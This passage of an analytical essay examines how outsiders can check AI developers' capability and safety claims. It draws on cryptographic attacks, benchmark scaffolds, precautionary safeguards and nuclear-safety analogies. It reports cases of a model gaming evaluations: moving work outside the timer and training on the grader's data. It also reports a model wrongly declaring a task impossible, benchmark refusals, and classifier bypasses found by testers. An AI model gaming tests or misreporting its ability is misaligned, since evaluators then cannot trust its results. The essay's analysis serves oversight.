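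Outsiders can check the attack on the weakened version by running the code. The attack remains impractical at the sizes proposed for real use, so for those they have to follow the mathematics. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, which gave them about a month to look for an error. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that they withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also acknowledges the weakness, although one of the university's own researchers helped develop HAWK. These responses are better evidence than an endorsement from one of Anthropic's partners would have been, because the designers had good reason to want the attack to fail.

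Anthropic's companion result is much harder to check. It is an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Anthropic calculates that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. Nobody can run it, though, because it would still need about 2^89 operations after the victim had encrypted 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. In the commentary, the cryptographer questions whether the speed-up would survive once somebody worked out all the details. Mythos Preview took a week to find the attack, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Outsiders would have to do a great deal of work on a result like this before they could draw any lower bound from it.

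### Committing to a result without revealing it

A developer whose model finds a flaw in widely used software can't responsibly publish the details until the maintainers have fixed it. In the meantime, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of a document describing the flaw. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing even a comma in the document produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its SHA-256 string, or to construct two documents with the same string.

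The finder writes a full description of the flaw, adds a long random number and publishes only the hash of the two together. Once the flaw is fixed, the finder releases the description and the random number so that anyone can recompute the hash. If it matches, the finder must have had that exact description when the hash was published. The random number prevents an attacker from working out the description early by hashing thousands of likely ones and checking for a match.

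Until the finder releases the document, however, the hash is no evidence that a flaw exists, since any document can be hashed. Even after the release, the hash doesn't prove that a model found the flaw, that nobody else had found it earlier, or that it is serious. The finder can also cheat by publishing hashes of 1,000 speculative reports and later releasing only the 50 that turn out to be right. To guard against this, the finder should say in advance how many hashes it has published and when it will release all the reports, and outsiders should count every unreleased report as a failure. If a developer publishes 200 hashes and releases 150 of the reports, of which 140 describe real flaws, the conservative score is 140 out of 200.

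### Was Mythos a leap?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as a "leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who accepted some of the results but complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the role of humans was unclear.

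Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers the public evidence and treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend among models since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

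Epoch explains that observers who thought the two models about equal were often looking at scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks close to saturation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a step up. On one of AISI's simulated networks, the released version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

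Epoch publishes its method, but some of its inputs are private. Many scores come from the developers' own system cards, and some of the tests are internal, including one at the security company XBOW that Epoch could not confirm further details about. The benchmarks also allow different numbers of tries, from one to 16. On one benchmark, some of the flaws probably don't permit the required attack, so Epoch treated 65% as full marks. This was one of its less certain choices, but it checked and found that any ceiling from 50% upwards gave much the same result.

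Epoch had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. These flaws are real and support a high lower bound on what Mythos Preview can find. But they don't show that it is far better than earlier models, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them. Showing such a large improvement requires a lower bound for the new model and an upper bound for the old one, and the new model's discoveries provide only the lower bound.

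Curl, a heavily audited code library, offers a fairer comparison because its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before Mythos Preview. The new model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better than the earlier tools. Mythos Preview may have been no better at finding flaws, or there may have been hardly any left to find. Epoch concludes that the model did improve sharply at exploiting flaws, but that it is unclear whether it improved at finding them. Epoch also thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

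### A discovery that the finders won't describe

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical rather than mistakes in particular programs. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name any algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

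A company with a practical attack on a cipher can prove that it has one without revealing how the attack works. An outsider makes up a secret key, gives the company whatever an attacker would normally see, and asks it to find the key. But this would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it works only if somebody can afford to run the attack. The companies could have published a hash of their findings instead, but the statement doesn't include one.

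Outsiders therefore have to rely on governments and on the companies' own behaviour. Two days before the statement, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His confirmation matters because the agency has cryptographic expertise and nothing obvious to gain from promoting an American company's model. But the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so it is hard to tell how independent its judgement is. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the US National Security Agency.

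The companies are also moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The move is expensive, which suggests that they believe their own claims. The National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up, while the British agency kept its existing timetable.

All this makes it very likely that the weaknesses exist, but gives little indication of how large they are. A weakness could be anything from an attack that recovers keys in an afternoon to a small reduction in the work of an impossible calculation, as with the weakened AES. Anthropic had also published research that week on quantum attacks against the newer standards, and outsiders could judge the size of that weakness. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes Vadim Lyubashevsky of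 IBM as saying that the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

The joint statement is even vaguer as evidence about AI, because it credits the discoveries to researchers who were testing models and doesn't state how much of the work the models did.

### What a correct result leaves open

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual enzyme system, somewhat like the CRISPR system biologists use to edit genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents then searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates, which Anthropic narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes.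 Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. He had used Claude extensively in that research, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that he had shared unpublished material with it. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he thought it possible that Claude had relied on this material, and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on it. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations. It also acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have discovered the repeating pattern. NDTV reports no established evidence that the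 company used Mestre's unpublished work.

Mestre's complaint supports the finding, since a second group had seen the same pattern, although nobody yet knows what the system does. But the complaint weakens the finding as evidence of what Claude can do by itself. The DNA sequences would be the same whether Claude found the pattern alone, somehow drew on Mestre's work or followed detailed hints from Anthropic's biologists. Telling these apart would require examining the training data, the prompts and the agents' logs, all of which are private.

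A machine-checked proof doesn't show where its idea came from either. OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and give infinite speeds, and Lean certified that the proof is correct. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking on the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge had been using on a related one. OpenAI denied it.

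Outsiders also cannot tell from a result how many attempts failed, or how much time, money and expertise it took. A published success looks the same whether the model succeeded once in 300 attempts or nearly always succeeds. Anthropic says that the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage fees, and that the person working with the model was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. These details matter for judging how many other people could do the same, but nobody can work them out from the attack code.

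A published result shows only that a particular combination of model, scaffold, people and budget succeeded at least once. That can still be enough to refute a safety claim. For example, a single working attack refutes a developer's claim that its model cannot find new attacks on serious cryptographic schemes, provided that attackers can get the same help the model received.

Published results can't support a claim that a capability is absent, because developers choose what to publish. In late November 2026, no published AI attack on cryptography targeted the mathematics of an algorithm in everyday use, but models had already found such attacks, which Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping secret.

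Even the developer can be misled when its model produces nothing. In its first runs on AES, Claude said that improvement was impossible and that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models tend to give up on problems they think are impossible and need a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote its scaffold to search for new ideas, and after a few more short, encouraging messages it found the faster attack. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, Anthropic could have reported in good faith that Claude was unable to improve on the best known attacks.

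## When a simple bound can replace a private analysis

A developer that says its model lacks a dangerous capability usually relies on some private evidence, but it can sometimes make its case without that evidence. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once its model lets an attacker find a serious flaw in well-defended software for less than $50,000 on average. The developer's security team estimates the current average at about $400,000, based on internal experiments, conversations with professional hackers and a good deal of judgement, none of which outsiders can check.

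The developer also has a cruder argument, based on 300 attempts by the model, all of which failed. It publishes the records and everything needed to repeat the attempts. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, so an attacker would need at least 100 attempts on average. Each attempt costs $1,000 at the developer's public prices, so finding a flaw would cost at least $100,000 on average. That is a quarter of the private estimate but still twice the threshold.

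The crude argument can replace the private analysis if it meets four conditions:

1. Outsiders can check all of its inputs.
2. Each simplification errs in the safe direction, and so does the combination.
3. The bound covers the same claim, model and conditions as the private analysis.
4. The result still clears the threshold.

If all four conditions hold, the conclusion is the same whether the true cost is $400,000 or $150,000. An argument that meets only three of them can be badly wrong.

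### How each condition can fail

If the developer had kept the records of the 300 attempts private, the arithmetic would be just as simple and the answer might be just as correct, but outsiders would have to trust that all 300 failed, which is hardly better than trusting the $400,000 figure.

The example does not fully meet the second condition. Ignoring the attacker's wages is cautious because wages would add to the cost, but using the public price is not, because some attackers will get access for less through stolen accounts or an illicit reseller. At half price, the average cost falls to $50,000, leaving no margin.

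Simplifications that are each cautious may not be cautious when combined. Suppose a developer instead claims that a model raises the share of beginners who can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure by less than 15 percentage points. The developer tests people with and without the model. To be cautious, it recruits people with some laboratory experience, who can make better use of the model's advice, and simplifies the procedure so that more of them will succeed. The invented results below illustrate the problem.

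| Participants and procedure | Success without the model | Success with the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, real procedure | 3% | 20% | 17 points |
| Experienced people, real procedure | 30% | 78% | 48 points |
| Beginners, simplified procedure | 30% | 78% | 48 points |
| Experienced people, simplified procedure | 86% | 98% | 12 points |

Either choice alone makes the model look more dangerous than it is. When the developer makes both, most participants succeed without help, so the model can improve their results only slightly. The developer would report a gain of 12 points and conclude the model was below the threshold, when the true gain is 17.

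A bound can also be correct but not relevant to the claim being made. The $100,000 is the average cost of finding a flaw. If the developer had promised that nobody with $50,000 could find one, the same evidence would not support that promise. That amount buys 50 attempts, which at a 1% success rate give about a 40% chance of at least one success.

The model or its surroundings may change too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that builds on somebody else's model may not control when the provider updates it. One remedy is to give the argument an expiry condition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) that allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and scaffolds, and for some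 further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

Finally, the bound may fall short of the threshold. With only 100 failures, the developer could not rule out a success rate of 3% and an average cost as low as $33,000. The private estimate of $400,000 might still be right, but the developer would have to run more tests, narrow its claim or let others examine the private analysis.

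### Publishing the break-even value

The weak point in the cost example is how much cheaper a determined attacker could make each success, through discounts or better tools. The developer's specialists may have a private estimate of this, say a factor of 1.3. The developer can publish the break-even value, the factor at which the conclusion would change, instead of asking outsiders to believe the private estimate.

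After *n* failures at a price of *c* each, the lower bound on the attacker's average cost is about *nc*/3. If the threshold is *T*, the break-even factor is

*k* = *nc* / (3*T*).

With 300 failures at $1,000 and a threshold of $50,000, *k* is 2. Readers can find this worrying without seeing the specialists' work, because halving the price of access or doubling the success rate with a better scaffold would alone be enough to reach the threshold. A reader who knows about Project Naptime's 14-fold gain should reject the developer's argument, even if the private estimate of 1.3 happens to be right.

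To strengthen the argument by raising the break-even factor to 14, the developer needs 2,100 failures in a row, which cost $2.1 million at public prices. In general, the formula implies that the developer must spend three times the product of the threshold and the factor it wants to cover. A developer can afford that for a threshold of $50,000 but probably not for one of $50 million.

When several uncertain factors multiply, the developer should publish a break-even value for their combined effect. If that value is a factor of 2, neither a 30% discount nor a scaffold that succeeds 1.5 times as often reaches it alone, but together they cut the cost per success by a factor of about 2.1.

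Break-even reasoning works best for quantities that readers know something about, such as prices, wages or working hours. When Anthropic argued that Claude Mythos Preview had not doubled the pace of its research, it considered how much more productive its staff would have to become for that to happen. The method is much less useful for very rare disasters. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If 100 people a year tried to use a model for such an attack, the risk would be acceptable only if each had less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Hardly anyone could judge whether that is plausible, and demonstrating it by testing would take about three billion attempts without a success.

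### Assuming the worst

A developer can avoid the calculation by assuming that its model has crossed the threshold and applying the safeguards. Engineers routinely do this. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, describes a store of radioactive packages that might overheat if the ventilation failed. If the consequences of a release would be small enough to meet the store's safety criteria, the engineers can assume that a release happens instead of proving that it can't.

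Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a decision of this kind. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Anthropic requires it for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model was that capable. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers thought it was qualitatively different from any model they had seen. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and applied the safeguards as "a precautionary measure" that it might later withdraw.

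OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) takes what it calls "a precautionary approach" and treats the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although the company did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's previous models had already been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together cross it even if none looked important alone.

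The test results were mixed. On ten biology questions that required an extensive literature search, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored below the median human expert. Seven biosecurity experts thought it might reduce days of research to minutes, but that its mistakes could set someone with moderate experience back by months. OpenAI could have argued over this evidence for a long time. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the extra protections. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. OpenAI later used almost the same wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

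Both decisions were sensible, largely because the companies had safeguards ready with tolerable drawbacks. Anthropic had begun preparing after its previous release, partly to gain practice before it needed the safeguards. Its main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to block few legitimate requests and moderately raise its computing costs, and it offered exemptions to vetted customers.

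A developer that classifies a model as a precaution still needs an upper bound on capability. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to determine that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. It also released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard, on the grounds that Sonnet 4 had not come near the ASL-3 threshold. Outsiders therefore still had both of these safety claims to check.

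They also had to judge whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic's testers, including members of the public paid to look for weaknesses, found a few potentially effective ways around the classifiers. The company said it had found remedies. A developer that assumes the worst about its model still needs good evidence that its safeguards work, and some of that evidence will be private for the reasons given earlier.

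The approach fails where no adequate safeguard exists. If a developer assumes that its model might pursue aims of its own and evade every known form of control, the only safeguard left may be not to use the model at all. The developer then has a strong incentive to investigate whether its assumption is true. Even a workable safeguard can make a model less useful, as Claude Fable 5's refusals of benchmark tasks showed. A government planning its defences against biological attack also needs to know whether models really can help novices, and a precautionary classification does not establish that.

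### The choice in US nuclear rules

Since 1988, American nuclear regulators have let operators choose between a simple bound and a realistic analysis for accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water, for example through a broken pipe. An operator must show by calculation that the emergency cooling system would keep the metal tubes around the fuel at or below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and meet several other limits.

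The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* lets a reactor's operator analyze an accident in either of two ways. The operator can use a realistic model, but must then compare it with experiments, estimate the uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. Or it can follow the method prescribed in *Appendix K to Part 50*, which normally requires it to assume that the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power, that the fuel's radioactive decay gives off 1.2 times the standard amount of heat, and that the most damaging single failure has disabled part of the cooling system.

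Appendix K also covers assumptions whose safe direction isn't obvious. Jammed coolant pumps might make the fuel hotter or cooler than freely turning ones, so the operator has to assume whichever gives the higher temperature. The operator must also try at least three values across a set range for the flow out of the broken pipe, and go lower if the worst result seems to occur below that range. An AI developer could do the same with the laboratory study by testing all four combinations of participants and procedures and reporting the largest gain.

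Until 1988 the recipe was compulsory. In the Federal Register (1988), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that years of research had shown real temperatures would be much lower than the recipe predicted. The excess caution restricted the operation of some reactors and made their electricity more expensive. It could also lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures, because engineers were designing for an accident that would not happen as calculated. Operators with little room under the temperature limit therefore had good reason to pay for a realistic analysis. Others had plenty of room and nothing to gain from one. Most of those who commented on the question wanted the Commission to keep the recipe available indefinitely, and it did.

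One critic told the Commission that large safety margins were not a problem. The Commission replied that such margins had served the public well in 1974, when engineers knew little about how the cooling systems would perform, but that margins should shrink as knowledge grows. This is a good argument for reactors, where experiments had reduced the uncertainty. AI evaluators are closer to the position of the engineers in 1974, since they have no settled way to measure how much elicitation might improve. Margins are also easier to reduce than to restore. When the Commission later proposed relaxing the 2% allowance for power, Powers, writing for its advisory committee in *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50*, complained that nobody was considering the effect of the smaller margin.

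### Objections to cautious bounds

When an estimate combines several cautious assumptions, their margins multiply. The Safety Case Forum gives the example of a radiation dose that depends on three uncertain quantities. If an engineer sets each at ten times its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times too high, and most professionals would find the result absurd. If a developer multiplied three such margins in an argument about AI, its estimate would rarely fall below any threshold.

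A bound's excess matters only when the bound fails, because a bound that is 1,000 times too high but still below the threshold is sufficient. When it fails, the developer can find the assumption that adds most to the excess and replace it with a measurement. In another version of the radioactive store example, engineers spent weeks planning an extra fan, a backup generator and strict new operating rules. Then specialists re-examined how the packages lost heat and found that no release could reasonably occur. Nuclear engineers now rarely make every assumption pessimistic. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), they commonly combine realistic computer models with cautious assumptions about the starting conditions and available equipment, and keep the fully conservative method for areas where knowledge is limited.

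A more serious problem is that pessimistic assumptions can hide how an accident would happen. The IAEA lists this among the method's drawbacks, along with the risk that cautious assumptions cancel each other out. The Safety Case Forum describes a tank of hot radioactive liquid whose designers installed four cooling coils to cope with the worst case. In use, the coils cooled the liquid too much, so operators shut two down. The extra coils created a new hazard that nobody seems to have considered at the time. An unused coil could leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would flow out past the shielding when somebody turned the coil back on.

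Similarly, an AI developer that assumes its model can help with every stage of a biological attack may never find out which stages it really helps with, and may then build safeguards around the wrong ones. A crude bound may justify releasing the model with those safeguards, but the developer's engineers need a realistic analysis to design them well.

Conservative bounds can also cause false alarms. At one British nuclear site, an overestimate of radiation led to the installation of a system to lock a door whenever fuel came near. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened, because the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock or to concern anyone. The Safety Case Forum warns that such episodes can discredit the whole process of safety analysis. If AI companies repeatedly announce that a model may be able to help make weapons and nothing follows, people may stop listening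 before a model really can. Clear labels help, and the Forum recommends labelling every cautious or optimistic assumption. Anthropic and OpenAI both said plainly that they were acting as a precaution and had not established that the model was dangerous.

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can choose its bound after it knows the result. A developer with a private estimate can try many defensible simplifications until one clears the threshold. Suppose it calculates ten independent bounds, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and publishes the most favourable. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%, and the wrong ones are likely to look the most favourable. Every assumption in the published bound might still look reasonable by itself.

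Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the method, the threshold and the number of attempts before they run the test, and by reporting any other bounds they calculated. Anthropic says it decided to apply ASL-3 to its next top model before it had established whether the model would need it, so the decision is harder to dismiss as a response to inconvenient results. But developers can also change their commitments. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for doing so around the time of the Opus 4 release. When a commitment changes, it protects outsiders only if they can see the earlier version and the reasons for the change.

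### When the private analysis should be disclosed too

A developer should disclose its private analysis whenever that analysis contradicts the public bound. If the security team had estimated $80,000 instead of $400,000, the developer could still have published its lower bound of $100,000 and cleared the threshold. But only the developer would have known that at least one of the two figures was wrong.

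Disclosure also matters when the bound clears the threshold narrowly, as with the break-even factor of 2, because a small mistake could reverse the conclusion. It matters too when the developer used private knowledge to decide which assumptions were cautious. Appendix K originally allowed a heat-transfer formula that researchers later found too optimistic under some conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission let operators with approved models keep using it, because comparisons with its own realistic calculations showed that those models were still very cautious overall. Without those calculations, the Commission would have had no good way to tell whether the models were still cautious.

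If the private analysis is too sensitive to publish, outside reviewers can check it in confidence. They only need to confirm that it doesn't contradict the public bound and that the developer hasn't left out a cheaper route to the same harm. This is easier than judging whether $400,000 is the right answer.

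## Scores that depend on internal scaffolds and unreleased tests

In the cost example, the developer published everything outsiders needed to repeat its 300 attempts, including the scaffold. Real developers often publish a score but keep the scaffold private, and sometimes the test too. Outsiders then can't rerun the test or tell how much of the score is due to the model.

### What a scaffold does to a score

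ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, made a deliberately simple scaffold to compare models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

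ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next model scored at best 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. Lowering the model's "reasoning effort" setting from maximum to low cut the score to 17.5% with the standard scaffold, but made almost no difference with OpenAI's features. Somebody who knew the model and the benchmark, but not the scaffold or the setting, could have misjudged the score by more than 80 points.

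Scaffolds also determine which tools a model has. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of scaffolds changing scores ("harness" is another word for scaffold). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. More tools aren't always better. The software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to two.

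Extra attempts raise a score less than they would if the attempts were independent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, on one attempt and 68.7% within four. Four independent attempts would have solved 96%, so the model must have kept failing many of the same tasks. A scaffold can also generate several answers and submit only one. If the scaffold chooses at random, the extra answers add nothing, but if it can recognise a correct answer, the score approaches the chance that at least one is right.

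Finally, a scaffold limits how much computing the model can use. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page about a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, records that the institute raised its limit on text tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it. Hardware can also affect the result. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that a momentary rise in memory use could end a task that would otherwise have succeeded.

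Scaffold effects can be larger than the differences between models. With the standardised scaffold, the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro scored within 4.9 points of one another, while Opus 4.5 gained about twice that from Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. Their evidence comes mostly from public leaderboards, where more than the scaffold may differ, but a controlled experiment found effects of similar size. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the predictions in advance and found that the scaffold alone changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 points on a benchmark for general assistants.

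Some apparent scaffold effects are partly due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point difference between two scaffolds for GPT-4o, but on only 15 tasks. When the researchers repeated one test of a Claude model without changing anything, the score changed by 13 points.

Scaffolds hardly matter on simple question-and-answer tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI reports that different prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, gave scores between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to those from its reruns. But many of the capabilities that worry developers, such as hacking and automated research, call for long tasks with tools.

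To rerun such a test, an outsider needs the whole set-up, including how it handles long histories, how it chooses among answers, and its limits on text, time and memory.

### The kernel task

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a clear example with an internal test that asks a model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on a computer chip. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours.

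| Model | Scaffold | Best speedup | Equivalent human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190-fold | Less than 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252-fold | Between 8 and 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399-fold | More than 40 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427-fold | More than 40 hours |

Opus 4.6 rose from below the 8-hour mark with the standard scaffold to well above the 40-hour mark with the experimental one, and from last place to first. It looks weaker than its predecessor with the standard scaffold, but its experimental-scaffold score is higher than that of Mythos Preview, a successor that Anthropic considered a striking advance. These scores don't show that Opus 4.6 is the better model, because the card gives no score for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold.

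If Anthropic had tried only the standard scaffold and used this task to argue that Opus 4.6 could not do 40 hours' worth of such work, the argument would have failed, even though the score of 190 looks comfortably below 300. The break-even factor was only 1.6, and the experimental scaffold multiplied the score by more than 2.2. Outsiders could not have discovered the problem without the task and a better scaffold.

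Anthropic did not make that argument and reported these scores only to compare models. By the time of Mythos Preview, recent models had passed the thresholds on nearly all the tasks in the suite. Each score is a model's best result, which tends to rise with more runs, and the table doesn't give the number of runs.

### Errors that only insiders could find

The Mythos Preview card also reports several mistakes Anthropic found in its own tests. A bug had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one) even when they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests of Opus 4.6, updated the scores, and said the changes did not affect its earlier conclusions. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, the grader had marked some successful answers as wrong.

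Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen in these tests before. In a task to speed up the training of a language model, it found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the real work there, so the clock measured almost nothing. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its model on them. Anthropic excluded the runs in which its checks found problems, and people reviewed every top-scoring run.

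Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these errors. A card that reports none may come from a developer that made none or from one that didn't look. The context limit and the grading errors could only lower scores, while the cheating raised them. A developer has more reason to look for errors that hurt it. Engineers will probably check the grader if a model does badly on a benchmark used in advertising, but fewer people will wonder whether something broke if it does badly on a test for dangerous capabilities, because that result lets the company release the model.

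Outsiders with access to the models could have caught the Cybench error by running the public challenges themselves, but they couldn't have checked scores on an internal test this way.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark shows how long errors can survive in an unpublished test. Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private. Expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version a month later, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems that had errors at 42%. A developer's hurriedly written internal test may well have a higher error rate, since even careful testing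 specialists missed this many.

### The two scores of o3

FrontierMath was already the subject of the best-known dispute over a score that nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rivals solved about 2%. The company released o3 the following April. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch then tested the released model and got about 10%.

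The gap had several possible explanations. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said in December that the high figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing to answer. Dataconomy (2025) adds that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal scaffold or more computing. It also noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's.

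ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was also a different model from the December preview, adapted for chat and with less computing power available. On ARC Prize's first benchmark, the preview had scored 76% or 88%, depending on how much computing power it used. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium.

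OpenAI's 25% may therefore have been an accurate lower bound on what the preview could do with a lot of computing power, but it was a badly misleading description of the product that customers later received. Outsiders could not work out how much of the gap came from the model, the scaffold, the computing power or the choice of problems. ARC Prize had tested the preview on its own puzzles, but OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself and then released a different model.

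Epoch's ties to OpenAI made matters worse. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to much of it, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. Epoch received that permission only just before the o3 announcement. Epoch did publish a result that embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence that Epoch is independent.

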